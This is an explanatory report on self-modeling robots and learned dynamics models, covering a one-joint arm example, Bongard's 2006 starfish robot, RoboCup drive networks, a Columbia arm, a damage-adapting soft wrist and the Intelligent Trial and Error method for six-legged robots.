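# Self-modeling robots and learned dynamics models that include the agent

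## What it means for a machine to model itself

A self-model is a machine's model of some part of itself, which it uses for prediction. It may represent the length of a leg, the weight of a tool in the gripper, the charge in a battery, or the odds that the next grasp will fail. Most robots start with some form of self-model because engineers write a description of the body into the control software. Some robots learn or correct that description using their own sensor readings. Examples range from a four-legged robot in 2006 that inferred the arrangement of its own limbs to humanoid robots in 2026 that pick out their own body in a camera image containing other bodies.

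The practical reason for learning the description is that a hand-written one goes out of date as joints wear, legs break, and mechanics swap motors. Soft robots are the extreme case. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues note in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) that a flexible actuator may last only hours or even minutes in continuous use, and that two actuators of the same design can differ markedly.

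"Self" in this literature mostly means "this machine". Hod Lipson, a Columbia University engineer who has worked on several of these robots, described one robot's self-awareness as "trivial compared to that of humans" in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022). The psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five human selves, including a private self and a conceptual one. The review *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) covers only the lowest, the bodily or "ecological" self, and nearly all robot self-models are at about that level.

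### The loop between agent and environment

The vocabulary comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and chooses an action. The state then changes. The rule or network the agent uses to choose actions is its policy.

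Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the change of state as a probability distribution:

p(next state | state, action)

A forward model is a function that predicts the next state, or the next sensor reading, from the current state and an action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and whose state is just its battery charge, high or low. If the charge is high and the robot searches for cans, the charge stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. These probabilities are a complete forward model for that one state and action.

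The same chapter places the robot's body, including its motors, linkages and sensors, in the environment because the agent cannot change these things at will. The agent can choose a motor voltage, for example, but not where the arm ends up. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, counts the body as part of the agent, but its controller (the part that picks the commands) still treats body and surroundings together. The choice of convention makes no difference to learning, because a program that learns to predict whatever lies beyond its commands will also learn about its body.

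A world model is a learned forward model of the agent's whole situation, usually including its body, in which the agent can try out actions before taking them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a predictor of the "external world", whereas *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) includes how the robot itself changes under its actions. The wider definition suits robots better, because a prediction of where a cup will go depends on where the hand will go.

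An inverse model infers the action that led from one state or image to the next. When it is given a desired next state instead of an observed one, its output is a proposed action.

To plan with a forward model, a robot predicts the results of candidate actions, compares them with the goal, and executes the best candidate. Because predictions become less accurate further ahead, a planner often executes only the first action of its plan and then plans again from the new observation. A robot can also use its model to train a policy. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, did this with six simulated robots. Each robot moved at random, a network learned a self-model from the recorded motion, and a policy then trained only on the self-model's predictions. They used one self-model of a simulated four-legged robot to train walking and later jumping, without collecting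 new data on its body.

With 1,000 recorded states, the advantage over learning the task directly rose with the number of ways the robot could move (R² = 0.90), but this correlation comes from only six robots and is suggestive at best. On a real robot with twelve motors, the team reports a 3,000% improvement, but that percentage is close to meaningless because the comparison robot never managed to walk forward. The reuse across tasks is better supported.

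A machine can also adapt without modeling itself. Avtges and colleagues contrast self-modeling with methods that adjust the policy directly until it works. Those methods can do very well on a well-defined task, but they leave the robot with no description of its body to use for anything else.

### An arm with one joint

Take an arm that pivots at its base like a clock hand. A motor sets its angle above the horizontal, and a sensor measures x, the horizontal distance from the pivot to the tip. Nobody has told the control program the arm's length, L. Trigonometry gives

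x = L cos(angle)

This is a forward model, which takes a commanded angle and predicts a reading. For simplicity, we assume that the motor always reaches the commanded angle, so the model puts all its probability on a single reading. Engineers call a map from joint angles to tip position forward kinematics, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues count it among the simplest self-models.

The program commands 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, and the sensor reads 0.25 m, so the arm's length is L = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 m. Then an accident snaps off part of the arm. The same command now gives a reading of 0.15 m, so L = 0.3 m. The self-model now has the damaged arm's length, although the program has no code that checks for damage.

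Real sensors are noisy, so the program would take several readings and choose the L that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured x. For this arm, that L is the sum of x × cos(angle) over all readings, divided by the sum of cos²(angle). Control engineers call this kind of model fitting "system identification", and Avtges and colleagues describe self-modeling as an extension of it. A full-size arm has more unknowns. *Configuration-Dependent Robot Kinematics Model and Calibration* (2025) frames the problem as estimating the direction of every joint axis and the offset along every link from measured joint angles and tool positions.

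At a commanded angle of 90 degrees, the arm points straight up and the cosine is zero. The sensor then reads zero whether the arm is 0.5 m long, 0.3 m or anything else, so the reading carries no information about L. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, because the available data cannot tell two candidate models apart. Angles near 90 degrees also give poor estimates. A sensor error of 1 cm shifts the estimate of L by 2 cm at 60 degrees and by more than 11 cm at 85.

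The same problem arises in calibrating full-size robots, where some parameters drop out of the data when a joint stays near certain values. *A Unified Calibration Framework for Coordinate and Kinematic Parameters in Dual-Arm Robots* (2026) therefore calls for measurements in varied postures that avoid those values. In *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robot Kinematic Calibration*, Daş, Touma and Burdick (2024) have the algorithm choose each new measuring pose based on the earlier measurements. This can reduce the number of measurements needed, which is useful for an arm on a short, battery-powered mission to an icy moon.

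A self-model can also be wrong because the learner's possible models leave out the true explanation. Suppose that nothing snapped and the angle sensor slipped, so that a commanded 60 degrees is really 72.5. The full-length arm then also gives a reading of 0.15 m, and the program wrongly calculates that L = 0.3 m. A second reading at a commanded 0 degrees would expose the error, since a short arm would give 0.30 m and the slipped one gives about 0.49 m. But the program can correct the error only if its possible models include a slipped sensor. The set of possible models a learner can choose among, fixed before it sees any data, is its hypothesis space. Here that space contains only lengths, so the fit to both readings gives L = 0.45 m, which describes neither arm, and more readings of the same arm would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

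Humanoid robots also have joint-sensor offsets of this kind. In *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate them by having the robot shift its posture while both feet stay planted, so that any apparent movement of one foot relative to the other must come from error in the body model. Because the hip, knee and ankle bend about parallel axes, the foot's orientation reveals only the sum of their three offsets. An error of one degree at the hip and minus one at the knee, for example, leaves the foot's tilt unchanged. The foot's position adds a little information, but not much on a compact leg. On the A3, one of the paper's two robots, turning and tilting the hip during data collection helps to separate the hip's offset from the others. For the knee, the robot stands straight-legged for about five seconds, and the calibration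 treats the knee as being at its mechanical zero. Lu and colleagues note that this assumption selects one way of dividing up the sum and does not make the separate offsets observable.

Calibration still reduced the typical error in foot height on recordings not used in the fit, from 4.26 to 2.20 mm on the A3 and from 8.03 to 1.43 mm on the A2, whose joint order makes the offsets harder to separate. So a self-model can predict well even when some of its individual numbers rest on an assumption.

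Back to the one-joint arm, which has an object to touch at x = 0.25 m. Solving the forward model for the angle gives

angle = arccos(target / L)

With L = 0.3 m, the arm reaches a target at x = 0.25 m when its angle is about 33.6 degrees. A program still using the old length of 0.5 m would command 60 degrees and stop 10 cm short. The shortened arm can't reach a target at 0.4 m, so the formula has no solution and the program can reject the attempt before moving. For targets short of full reach, the formula has a second solution, because the same angle below the horizontal puts the tip at the same x. Robots with more joints have many more solutions and usually no formula, so the program has to search for good joint angles by trying them in the model.

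### The action as a free input

The equation x = L cos(angle) describes the arm, but not the program that fits L, the memory that stores L, or the step that chooses the angle. The angle is a free input, meaning a quantity that the model takes as given and does not predict. The model predicts the reading at 20 degrees and at 60 degrees, but not which of the two angles will occur.

Zhu's introduction shows where the missing part went. The probability of an action together with its result splits into two factors (leaving out the task, on which Zhu also conditions):

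p(action, next observation | history) = p(action | history) × p(next observation | history, action)

The first factor on the right is the policy and the second is the forward model. Self-modeling robots learn the forward model to plan with it. Planning requires a model that takes the action as an input, because the robot has to compare possible actions, most of which it will never take. Some models don't take the action as an input. As Zhu points out, a network that learns to predict video from unlabeled footage implicitly averages over whatever the people or robots in the footage tended to do. This limits its use for planning.

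Zhu also assumes, for simplicity, an agent with a fixed body, and mentions that a variable b could represent the body where bodies differ. In the one-joint arm, b is just L, and learning a self-model means estimating b. No comparable variable represents the program that does the fitting. If a processor fault garbled every stored value of L, the tip would miss its targets and no choice of L would explain the misses.

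Simulated agents can leave themselves out of their models with less risk than real ones can. As *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) observes, their policy-selection algorithm and basic set of actions are typically insulated from the simulated world, so nothing that happens there can damage them. A robot's processor is inside its body, where a bad fall can break it.

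### Five things a machine can model about itself

The simplest thing for a machine to model about itself is its body structure: which parts it has, how they connect, and what space they fill. A model of structure can leave out physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength, which determine how the body moves under force. In the one-joint arm, the length L is part of the structure and determines where the tip is at 60 degrees, while the arm's mass and the motor's friction determine how long it takes to get there. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the space that a humanoid's body occupies at given joint angles. The network doesn't model weight or balance, so the team had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

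A machine may also need to work out which things it controls. If a camera measures the tips of two identical arms, only the machine's own tip will follow L cos(angle) as the program varies its commands. Chen and colleagues call this the question "which body is mine?" and treat it as separate from self-modeling in their narrower sense, since a robot has to know which body to study before it can study it. In this report, it also counts as a self-model, because the answer is a prediction of what will move on command.

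Internal condition covers what changes inside the machine while its design stays the same, such as battery charge, temperature, or a failing component. The can-collecting robot's two charge levels are a minimal example. The software for the soft wrist built by Avtges and colleagues is more detailed, describing each actuator by a list of 54 possible cuts and burns. The line between condition and structure is blurry, since a snapped arm could count as either.

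The last kind is competence, the machine's reliability at a task. For the one-joint arm, this could be the probability that the tip lands within 2 cm of a target. That probability depends on L, on the quality of the readings used to estimate L, and on where the target is. A program whose only reading came at 85 degrees should predict frequent misses. Many systems that model the body very well do not model their competence at all.

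A model of competence comes closest to covering the program itself, but it predicts how often the program's choices succeed and leaves out how the program makes them. Theorists have asked what it would take to leave nothing out on principle. They call this problem naturalized induction, and it concerns how a reasoner should learn about a world that it is physically part of. Bensinger lists it as an open problem in *Naturalized Induction* and wants a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as made of the same physical stuff as everything else. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the learning task as inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains the agent and computes it. The agent can't model itself in full detail, because a complete model would have to be as big as the agent. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine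 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where much of this theory originated, puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A robot with a working self-model has solved some piece of this problem, even if only the piece called L. The questions for each machine are which of its parts the model can represent, which parts its designers placed outside the model, and whether anything the machine observes could change that division.

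## A four-legged robot that works out its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then all at Cornell University, had a four-legged robot infer how its limbs fit together. The robot, which looked something like a starfish, had eight motorized joints, a sensor on each joint to confirm that the motor had reached its commanded angle, and two tilt sensors. The control program had no description of the layout and had to work out from the tilt readings which limbs were joined to each other.

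This is a harder version of the problem of the one-joint arm. The arm's program fitted a single length, while the starfish robot's program had to choose among whole bodies, including long chains of limbs and branching trees. It went about this in a loop:

1. The robot moves its joints to randomly chosen angles and records the resulting tilt.
2. The program builds 15 candidate self-models. Each one is a body in a physics simulator. An optimizer varies these bodies at random and keeps those whose simulated tilt best matches all the readings so far.
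3. The program searches for the action on which the 15 candidates disagree most about the tilt.
4. The robot performs that action, and the program goes back to step 2 with one more reading to fit.
5. After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches for a way of walking inside it. The robot then walks that way.

### Choosing the next movement

The one-joint arm shows why step 3 helps. Suppose two candidate lengths remain, 0.3 m and 0.5 m. At 90 degrees both predict a reading of zero, so that movement would not help choose between them. They predict 0.15 m and 0.25 m at 60 degrees, and 0.30 m and 0.50 m at 0 degrees. A program looking for the largest disagreement would command 0 degrees, where sensor noise is least likely to hide the difference. Machine-learning researchers call this way of choosing data "query by committee".

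Bongard and his colleagues compared their method with two versions that used random actions. One performed all 16 actions before fitting its models. The other refitted after every action, as the full method does, but chose the next action at random. Each version had 30 runs, with 16 physical actions and roughly 250,000 simulated trials per run. The team then removed part of a leg and repeated the comparison.

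| | Random actions, one fit at the end | Random actions, refitting each time | Actions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Refitting after each action made little difference on its own, so the gain came from the choice of actions. The counts of correct layouts are weak evidence taken alone, since two equally good methods would differ by at least 13 to 7 about one time in six. The error figures are much stronger evidence. After the damage, the full method was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against about 3 cm for the other two. But the remaining piece of leg was only 9.7 cm long, so a typical estimate was off by more than a fifth of its length.

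### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

The program has no access to the true layout and can't check its candidates against it. It can measure how much they disagree, and a little algebra connects the two. For any one action,

average of (prediction − reading)² = (average prediction − reading)² + variance of the predictions

The left side is the candidates' average error, which is unknown until the robot moves. The variance on the right is their disagreement, which the program can calculate beforehand. The other term on the right can't be negative, so wide disagreement means a large average error. Agreement doesn't guarantee a small error, because the candidates may all share the same mistake. For the arm with the slipped angle sensor, every candidate length could settle on 0.45 m and be wrong.

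The robot's results fit this picture, although the formula applies only loosely to the error the team measured, which was in the shape of the body. Across the 30 runs, disagreement was a usable but rough guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.425. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the runs by disagreement also sorts them by error, and 0 would mean no relation.

For the walking experiments, the team picked the run whose candidates agreed most. Seventeen of the 30 runs had ended with the wrong layout. The rule is fair because it uses only information available to the robot, but it means that the walking demonstration drew on 30 runs of 16 actions each, or 480 actions. A robot alone in the field would need to repeat the process or accept a better-than-even chance of settling on the wrong body layout. Koos, Cully and Mouret argue in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the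 T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) that reliable success would take many more than 16 tests, and they point to an earlier simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson that needed between 600 and 1,500.

### Walking inside the model

Using the chosen self-model, the program ran 30 separate searches for a gait, each from a different random start. The robot tried all 30 resulting gaits and, as a control, 30 random movement patterns. The optimized gaits carried it forward, while the random patterns showed no forward trend. The distances didn't match the predictions exactly, probably because of friction and because a symmetrical posture can tip either way.

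The program had learned the robot's body only from tilt readings and had never measured how far the robot traveled. It could still search for gaits that cover distance because its model of the robot was a body in a physics simulator, which calculates where a moving body ends up. A neural network trained on the same readings could have predicted only tilt. The team gave this as one reason for using explicit simulated bodies. Another was that a person can look at one and see whether it is right.

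When the lower part of one leg came off, the program restarted the loop from its best model, inferred that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait that kept the robot moving forward.

### What the designers supplied

The physics simulator was the largest piece of built-in knowledge, so the program did not have to discover gravity or how rigid parts push on each other. The designers also limited the hypothesis space to flat arrangements of eight limbs, which fixed the number of parts in advance.

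After the damage, the researchers restricted the program further, so that it kept the layout it had already inferred and could change only the sizes of the limbs. That suits a leg that has lost its lower half, because the program can model it as a shorter leg. The program could not have represented a limp motor or a loose joint, and would have had to model such a fault as a change of length, much as the one-joint arm's program did with its slipped sensor. It also could not have corrected a wrong layout from the first stage.

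The designers also decided whether the loop would model the robot's body or the world around it. Bongard (2007) used the same approach to have a robot build a physical model of its surroundings. By driving slowly, the robot could predict the much higher top speed at which it could safely cross a terrain.

### Soccer robots that modeled their own drive

The starfish robot had predecessors in RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. In the small-robot league, a camera above the field tracks the players and a central computer sends them commands by radio. The camera image is already out of date when a command arrives. Behnke, Egorova and colleagues found that, at speeds of up to 2 m/s, a robot could be as much as 20 cm from where the computer located it. They trained a neural network to predict the robot's actual position from the last six video frames and the commands sent over the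 same period.

Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used such a network as a simulator. It predicts where the robot will be next from 42 numbers, seven for each of the six frames (two for position, two for orientation and three for the command). Whenever the mechanics changed, the team could retrain the network instead of rewriting a physics model. The simulated paths reproduced the real robot's overshooting and slipping better than a simple model with constant friction.

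The same group then disconnected one of a robot's four motors. The computer observed the robot driving, relearned how it responded to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. According to their 2005 article, excerpted on the trade portal Expo21xx, the robot was "somewhat slower, but it can drive accurately again".

This led to a dispute over priority. *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a letter to *Science*, put forward the RoboCup machines as earlier examples, and the Expo21xx profile of Schmidhuber's laboratory calls them the first resilient machines to use continuous self-modeling. The claim looks fair for motion, but the RoboCup network did not represent wheels or motors, and Bongard's team claimed novelty for recovering a body's layout.

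The RoboCup network also couldn't distinguish changes in the robot from changes in the floor. Gloye and colleagues mention that a new carpet changes the wheels' grip. The network modeled only how the robot responded to commands, which a slippery carpet and a weak motor both affect. That is enough for driving accurately on the carpet, but someone deciding whether to replace the motor would need to know which of the two caused the change.

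### An arm that learned without a simulator

Thirteen years after the starfish robot, Lipson and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski, now at Columbia University, removed the physics simulator. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia's own account of the work, reports that they started with a four-jointed arm and no built-in knowledge of physics, geometry or motors. The arm moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. In under 35 hours of training on the recordings, a neural network learned a self-model whose predictions came within about 4 cm of the real arm.

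Kwiatkowski and Lipson called the self-model "task-agnostic" because the random motion wasn't related to any particular task. They then used it to make the arm pick up objects and drop them into a container. The arm succeeded every time when it could correct its estimated position at each step, and 44% of the time when it had to carry out the whole movement from the self-model without feedback. The 44% is the better measure of the model itself, because feedback contributed to the other result. The arm also wrote text with a marker.

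To imitate damage, the researchers replaced one part with a 3D-printed piece that lengthened the arm and changed the angle of the gripper. The system detected the mismatch and retrained its self-model on new random motion. The arm then resumed its task with little loss of performance.

This arm had far more freedom than the 2006 robot in what it could learn, but it needed 1,000 trajectories instead of 16 actions. It moved randomly rather than choosing informative actions. Nobody can read the length of a link from the network's weights.

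In *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019), simulated robots practiced tasks inside self-models of this kind, which cut the data needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The six robots of Kwiatkowski and colleagues later also practiced inside self-models.

### Cut, burned and glued actuators

The soft wrist that Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues built in 2026 has a more modest self-model and adapts much faster. Six actuators connect its two rigid plates. Each is a printed plastic lattice tube that lengthens when a motor twists it. The wrist has no force sensor, so a small camera inside measures how far the top plate has moved, and software infers the force from that movement. Cutting a strut in the lattice changes the stiffness, so the software infers the wrong force.

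The lattice makes damage easy to describe. A tube has 24 vertical and 21 horizontal links that a person can cut, and nine regions where heat can melt links together, for a total of 54 possible injuries. The team assumed that a tube with more than three injuries is useless, which still leaves about 26,000 combinations.

Avtges and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary to test every combination of cuts, which would be infeasible. In an ideal elastic lattice, the effects of separate cuts add up, so 54 sets of measurements would cover them all. Real tubes vary from one print to the next. The team recorded a little over six hours of data, most of it from tubes with one injury or none.

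From these recordings, one neural network learned to compress the list of injuries into three numbers, and a second learned to predict force and torque from those numbers and the tube's position. The program then picked 30 well-separated points in the compressed space. Each point, combined with the second network, is a candidate self-model of a tube with particular damage.

When a real tube is damaged, neither network changes. The program collects 30 seconds of motion, computes each of the 30 candidates' predictions, and finds the weighted sum of predictions that best fits the measured forces. This is the same least-squares calculation that gave the length of the one-joint arm, with a weight for each candidate in place of L. The whole process takes 37 seconds for a single tube.

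The starfish robot's program kept one candidate body and discarded the others. A weighted sum of candidates can describe tubes that match none of the 30, which helps with damage that nobody listed. The team tested this by mending tubes with glue. The mended tubes were about 9% stiffer or softer than they were originally, and the training data included no mended tubes. The program adapted to them with the same procedure it used for cuts.

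Adaptation reduced the squared error by 87% on average for single tubes with one cut. For the full wrist, it reduced error by 49% compared with using a model fitted to the wrist in a different state of repair. In a practical test, a robot arm slid the wrist along a curved surface by feel. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, it lost contact early and did not regain it. After adaptation, the damaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

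These results concern sensing only. During the tracing test, the arm moved while the wrist's motors were inactive. Adaptation also needs true force values to fit against. These came from a laboratory force sensor, although the team says lifting a known weight could serve instead. The program fits whatever motion it gets, but the team suggests that specially chosen movements, an idea the 2006 robot used, would make adaptation more efficient.

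### Modeling the damage or changing the behavior

Avtges and colleagues use the term control adaptation for adjusting the policy directly instead of self-modeling. Later work on six-legged robots takes this approach, including one robot that falls back on a stored map of behaviors. They say control adaptation often depends on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation made before the damage, whereas self-modeling can handle very large changes. Self-modeling was the only real option for the wrist, because a policy contains no estimate of force.

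The paper is inconsistent about how much data self-modeling needs, calling it relatively economical with data in one passage and data-hungry in another. The machines above support both descriptions. Much of what looks like quick learning after damage relies on knowledge supplied beforehand. The starfish robot needed 16 actions per run because its designers had given it a simulator and a narrow set of bodies. The Columbia arm had neither and needed 1,000 trajectories. The wrist needs 60 seconds of data, after six hours of recordings from single tubes.

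Self-modeling did poorly in the most direct comparison. Koos and colleagues wrote their own version of the 2006 procedure for a six-legged robot with 18 motors and ran it five times on the intact robot and five times after each of three kinds of damage. It found no working gait in any of the four cases, and a run took about 250 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing. Two methods that tried out gaits on the real robot did better in about 20 minutes. Koos and colleagues attribute the failure to body models that were sometimes wrong and to gaits that worked in simulation but failed on the floor. They were testing a rival to their own method, and they concede that more time and more actions might have improved the body models. The gap between simulation and the real robot is harder to dismiss, because it also hurt the gaits of the undamaged robot.

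Koos and colleagues' own method, T-Resilience, keeps a model of the intact robot and never corrects it. The program tries 25 gaits on the damaged robot, learns which kinds of gait don't match the model's predictions, and avoids them. It works well when a middle leg is missing, since plenty of gaits hardly use that leg. With a hind leg missing, about half of the trial gaits tipped the robot over, and the method did not do statistically significantly better than simple trial and error. The old model had become too inaccurate to be useful, and Koos and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot should first run Bongard's procedure to get a new one.

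## A six-legged robot that recovers without diagnosing the damage

T-Resilience did most of its computing after the damage, while the robot waited. Two of its inventors, Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, then joined Jeff Clune and Danesh Tarapore to build a method that does the long search in advance. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes this method, called Intelligent Trial and Error. The damaged robot looks for a gait that still works, guided by a large table of gaits that worked in simulation before the damage, and never works out which part has broken.

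### Thirteen thousand ways to walk

The robot has six legs and 18 motors. A gait is a list of 36 numbers, six per leg, which set how far, when and for how long the joints swing. Each number can take 21 values, which allows far more gaits than anyone could try.

The team therefore described each gait by only six numbers, the fraction of time that each leg touches the ground. If each fraction is rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The program keeps a table with one cell per combination, and each cell holds the fastest gait of that type found so far, along with its simulated speed. Cully and colleagues call the table a behavior-performance map. The algorithm that fills it is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites":

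1. The program simulates 400 random gaits on a model of the intact robot and files each one in its cell.
2. It picks a gait from the map at random, copies it, and gives each of the copy's 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the copy for five seconds and records the distance covered and the time each leg spent on the ground.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the copy goes in. The program then returns to step 2.

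After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. MAP-Elites keeps a slow gait as long as no faster one uses the legs in the same way, whereas an ordinary optimizer would have kept only the fastest gaits. The slower gaits matter because the fastest may all depend on the leg that later breaks.

### Correcting the map

When the robot slows down by more than a set amount, it starts testing gaits from the map. A depth camera on its back measures how far it travels in five seconds. Many of the map's speeds are now wrong, and the program corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs and gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every input. Here the input is a gait, described by its six contact fractions, and the output is its speed.

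A Gaussian process usually starts from the same guess everywhere. This one starts from the map, which is its prior (what it assumes before seeing any data), so it has to learn only where the damaged robot departs from the map. The predicted speed of a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (m − p)

P(x) is the speed the map gives for gait x. The list m holds the measured speeds of the gaits tested so far, and p holds the speeds the map gave them, so m − p lists the map's errors. The list k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait, from 1 for an identical gait down toward 0 for a very different one. K holds the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for noise, and keeps two nearly identical tests from counting double. After a single test, the formula reduces to the map's speed plus k times the map's error.

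Suppose the fastest gait in the map, A, reaches 0.40 m/s in simulation, but the robot, now missing a leg, manages only 0.10 m/s with it. The map's prediction was 0.30 m/s too high. Gait B differs from A only in keeping one leg on the ground for an extra 25% of the time, which gives a similarity of 0.75 under the team's settings. If the map predicted 0.38 m/s for B, that prediction falls by 0.75 × 0.30 m/s, to about 0.15 m/s. Gait C uses the legs very differently and has a similarity to A of only 0.06, so its prediction barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.28 m/s.

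The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where σ(x) is the uncertainty about gait x and κ is a constant that sets how much the robot favors the unknown. The uncertainty starts at 1 for every gait and shrinks around the gaits the robot has tried. With κ = 0.05, B scores about 0.19 and C about 0.33, so the robot tries C. The team chose a small κ because the map had already done most of the exploring.

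The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest prediction in the updated map. If C reaches 0.24 m/s and the highest prediction is now 0.25 m/s, the threshold is 0.225 m/s, so the robot stops and keeps C. Predictions fall when tested gaits are slower than predicted, so a badly damaged robot stops at a slower gait than a lightly damaged one. The search also stops after 20 tests, a limit that 2 of the 240 main runs reached.

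### Results on a walking robot and an arm

Cully and colleagues ran the method 40 times in each of six conditions and compared it with a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three legs on the ground.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After Intelligent Trial and Error (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
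| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage that came without a repair, the median search took 66 seconds and 8 trials.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it doesn't adapt. A more informative experiment, run in simulation with each leg removed in turn, compared the full method with versions missing some of its parts. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 m/s, trying gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s, and the same kind of optimizer working on the 36 original numbers without the map reached 0.04 m/s. Most of the recovery therefore comes from the map, and the Gaussian process adds about the last fifth of the speed.

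Some robots can recover without a map. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, simulated soft robots built from small grids of cells and disabled a fifth of their actuators. The search started from the old gait, tried three random variations of it, and then used a Gaussian process to choose six more trials. It improved on the old gait in 69 of 75 bodies, counting the worse of two damage cases for each. But in 13 of the 75, the damage had not made the old gait worse, so this was probably an easier problem than walking on five legs.

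Cully and colleagues also tested an arm with eight joints that drops a ball into a bin. Its map holds one posture for each of about 11,000 gripper positions. The team damaged the arm in 14 ways, such as jamming a joint at 45 degrees, and ran each case 15 times. In 12 cases, the gripper came within 5 cm of the bin's center in every run. In the other two, it did so in 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were not in the map. The map limits this robot much as the hypothesis space limited the one-joint arm with the slipped sensor, since extra trials can't make up for postures missing from the map.

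### Whether the robot has a self-model

The map predicts how fast this robot will go with each gait, so it is a self-model, but only of performance at a single task. It does not represent the length of a leg or the state of a motor. The simulator that produced the map does model the robot's body, but only when intact, using masses that the engineers measured and entered, and the robot never corrects that model.

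After the robot lost its left middle leg, most of the gaits in the map that were still predicted to perform well barely used that leg. A person could guess the damage from the map, but the program does not, and a failed motor could produce much the same pattern.

The map also can't distinguish changes in the robot from changes in the ground. A slope and a broken leg both make gaits slower than the map predicts, much as the RoboCup network couldn't distinguish a new carpet from a weak motor. This makes the method versatile. In simulation, it found good gaits on slopes of up to 10 degrees using a map made on flat ground. But the corrected map can't be used to predict whether the robot can still climb a step, for example, which the starfish robot's program could have tested on its simulated body.

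T-Resilience keeps more of a self-model because it continues to simulate the intact robot during the search. A second model uses the pattern of feet touching the ground to predict which gaits the simulation gets wrong. Koos and colleagues compare this to an injured person who learns which movements hurt without knowing why. They note that people who have lost a limb often still feel pain in it, which suggests to them that humans also keep an old self-model and learn separately what to avoid.

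The old model also provides a check on the robot's sensors. A simple local search on the same robot found several gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance covered. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the reported distance didn't match the simulator's prediction.

### The case for diagnosis

When Koos and colleagues tested Bongard's method directly, self-modeling found no working gait in any of four conditions. This failure was not simply due to a model too crude to describe the damage. Their version used five numbers per leg, two for segment lengths and three for whether each motor worked, so it could represent a dead motor, which the 2006 program could not. It also spent less time on the real robot than T-Resilience, 3.6 minutes against 6.3. Its long running time came from about a million simulations, which a faster computer would speed up.

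A faster computer would not close the gap between how the robot walks in simulation and how it walks on a real floor. On the undamaged robot, the median gait from the full self-modeling procedure covered about 4 cm in three seconds, against about 76 cm for T-Resilience. Intelligent Trial and Error handles this gap the same way it handles damage, since both cause errors in the map that the robot can measure and correct.

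Diagnosis looks much better when the robot doesn't have to do it itself. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, Farghdani and Chhabra (2025) gave a six-legged robot's program a list of its missing legs, and an optimizer searched for a gait in a detailed simulation of the damaged body. This restored walking in under an hour without any trial gaits on the real robot, which avoids the falls that trial and error can cause. The list records each leg only as working or missing, so the method treats a leg with one bad joint as missing. It also needs at least four working legs.

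Other researchers still try to automate the diagnosis. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a detector that identifies a damaged leg from a four-legged robot's proprioception, so that the controller can choose a suitable three-legged gait.

### Recovery without resets or a simulator

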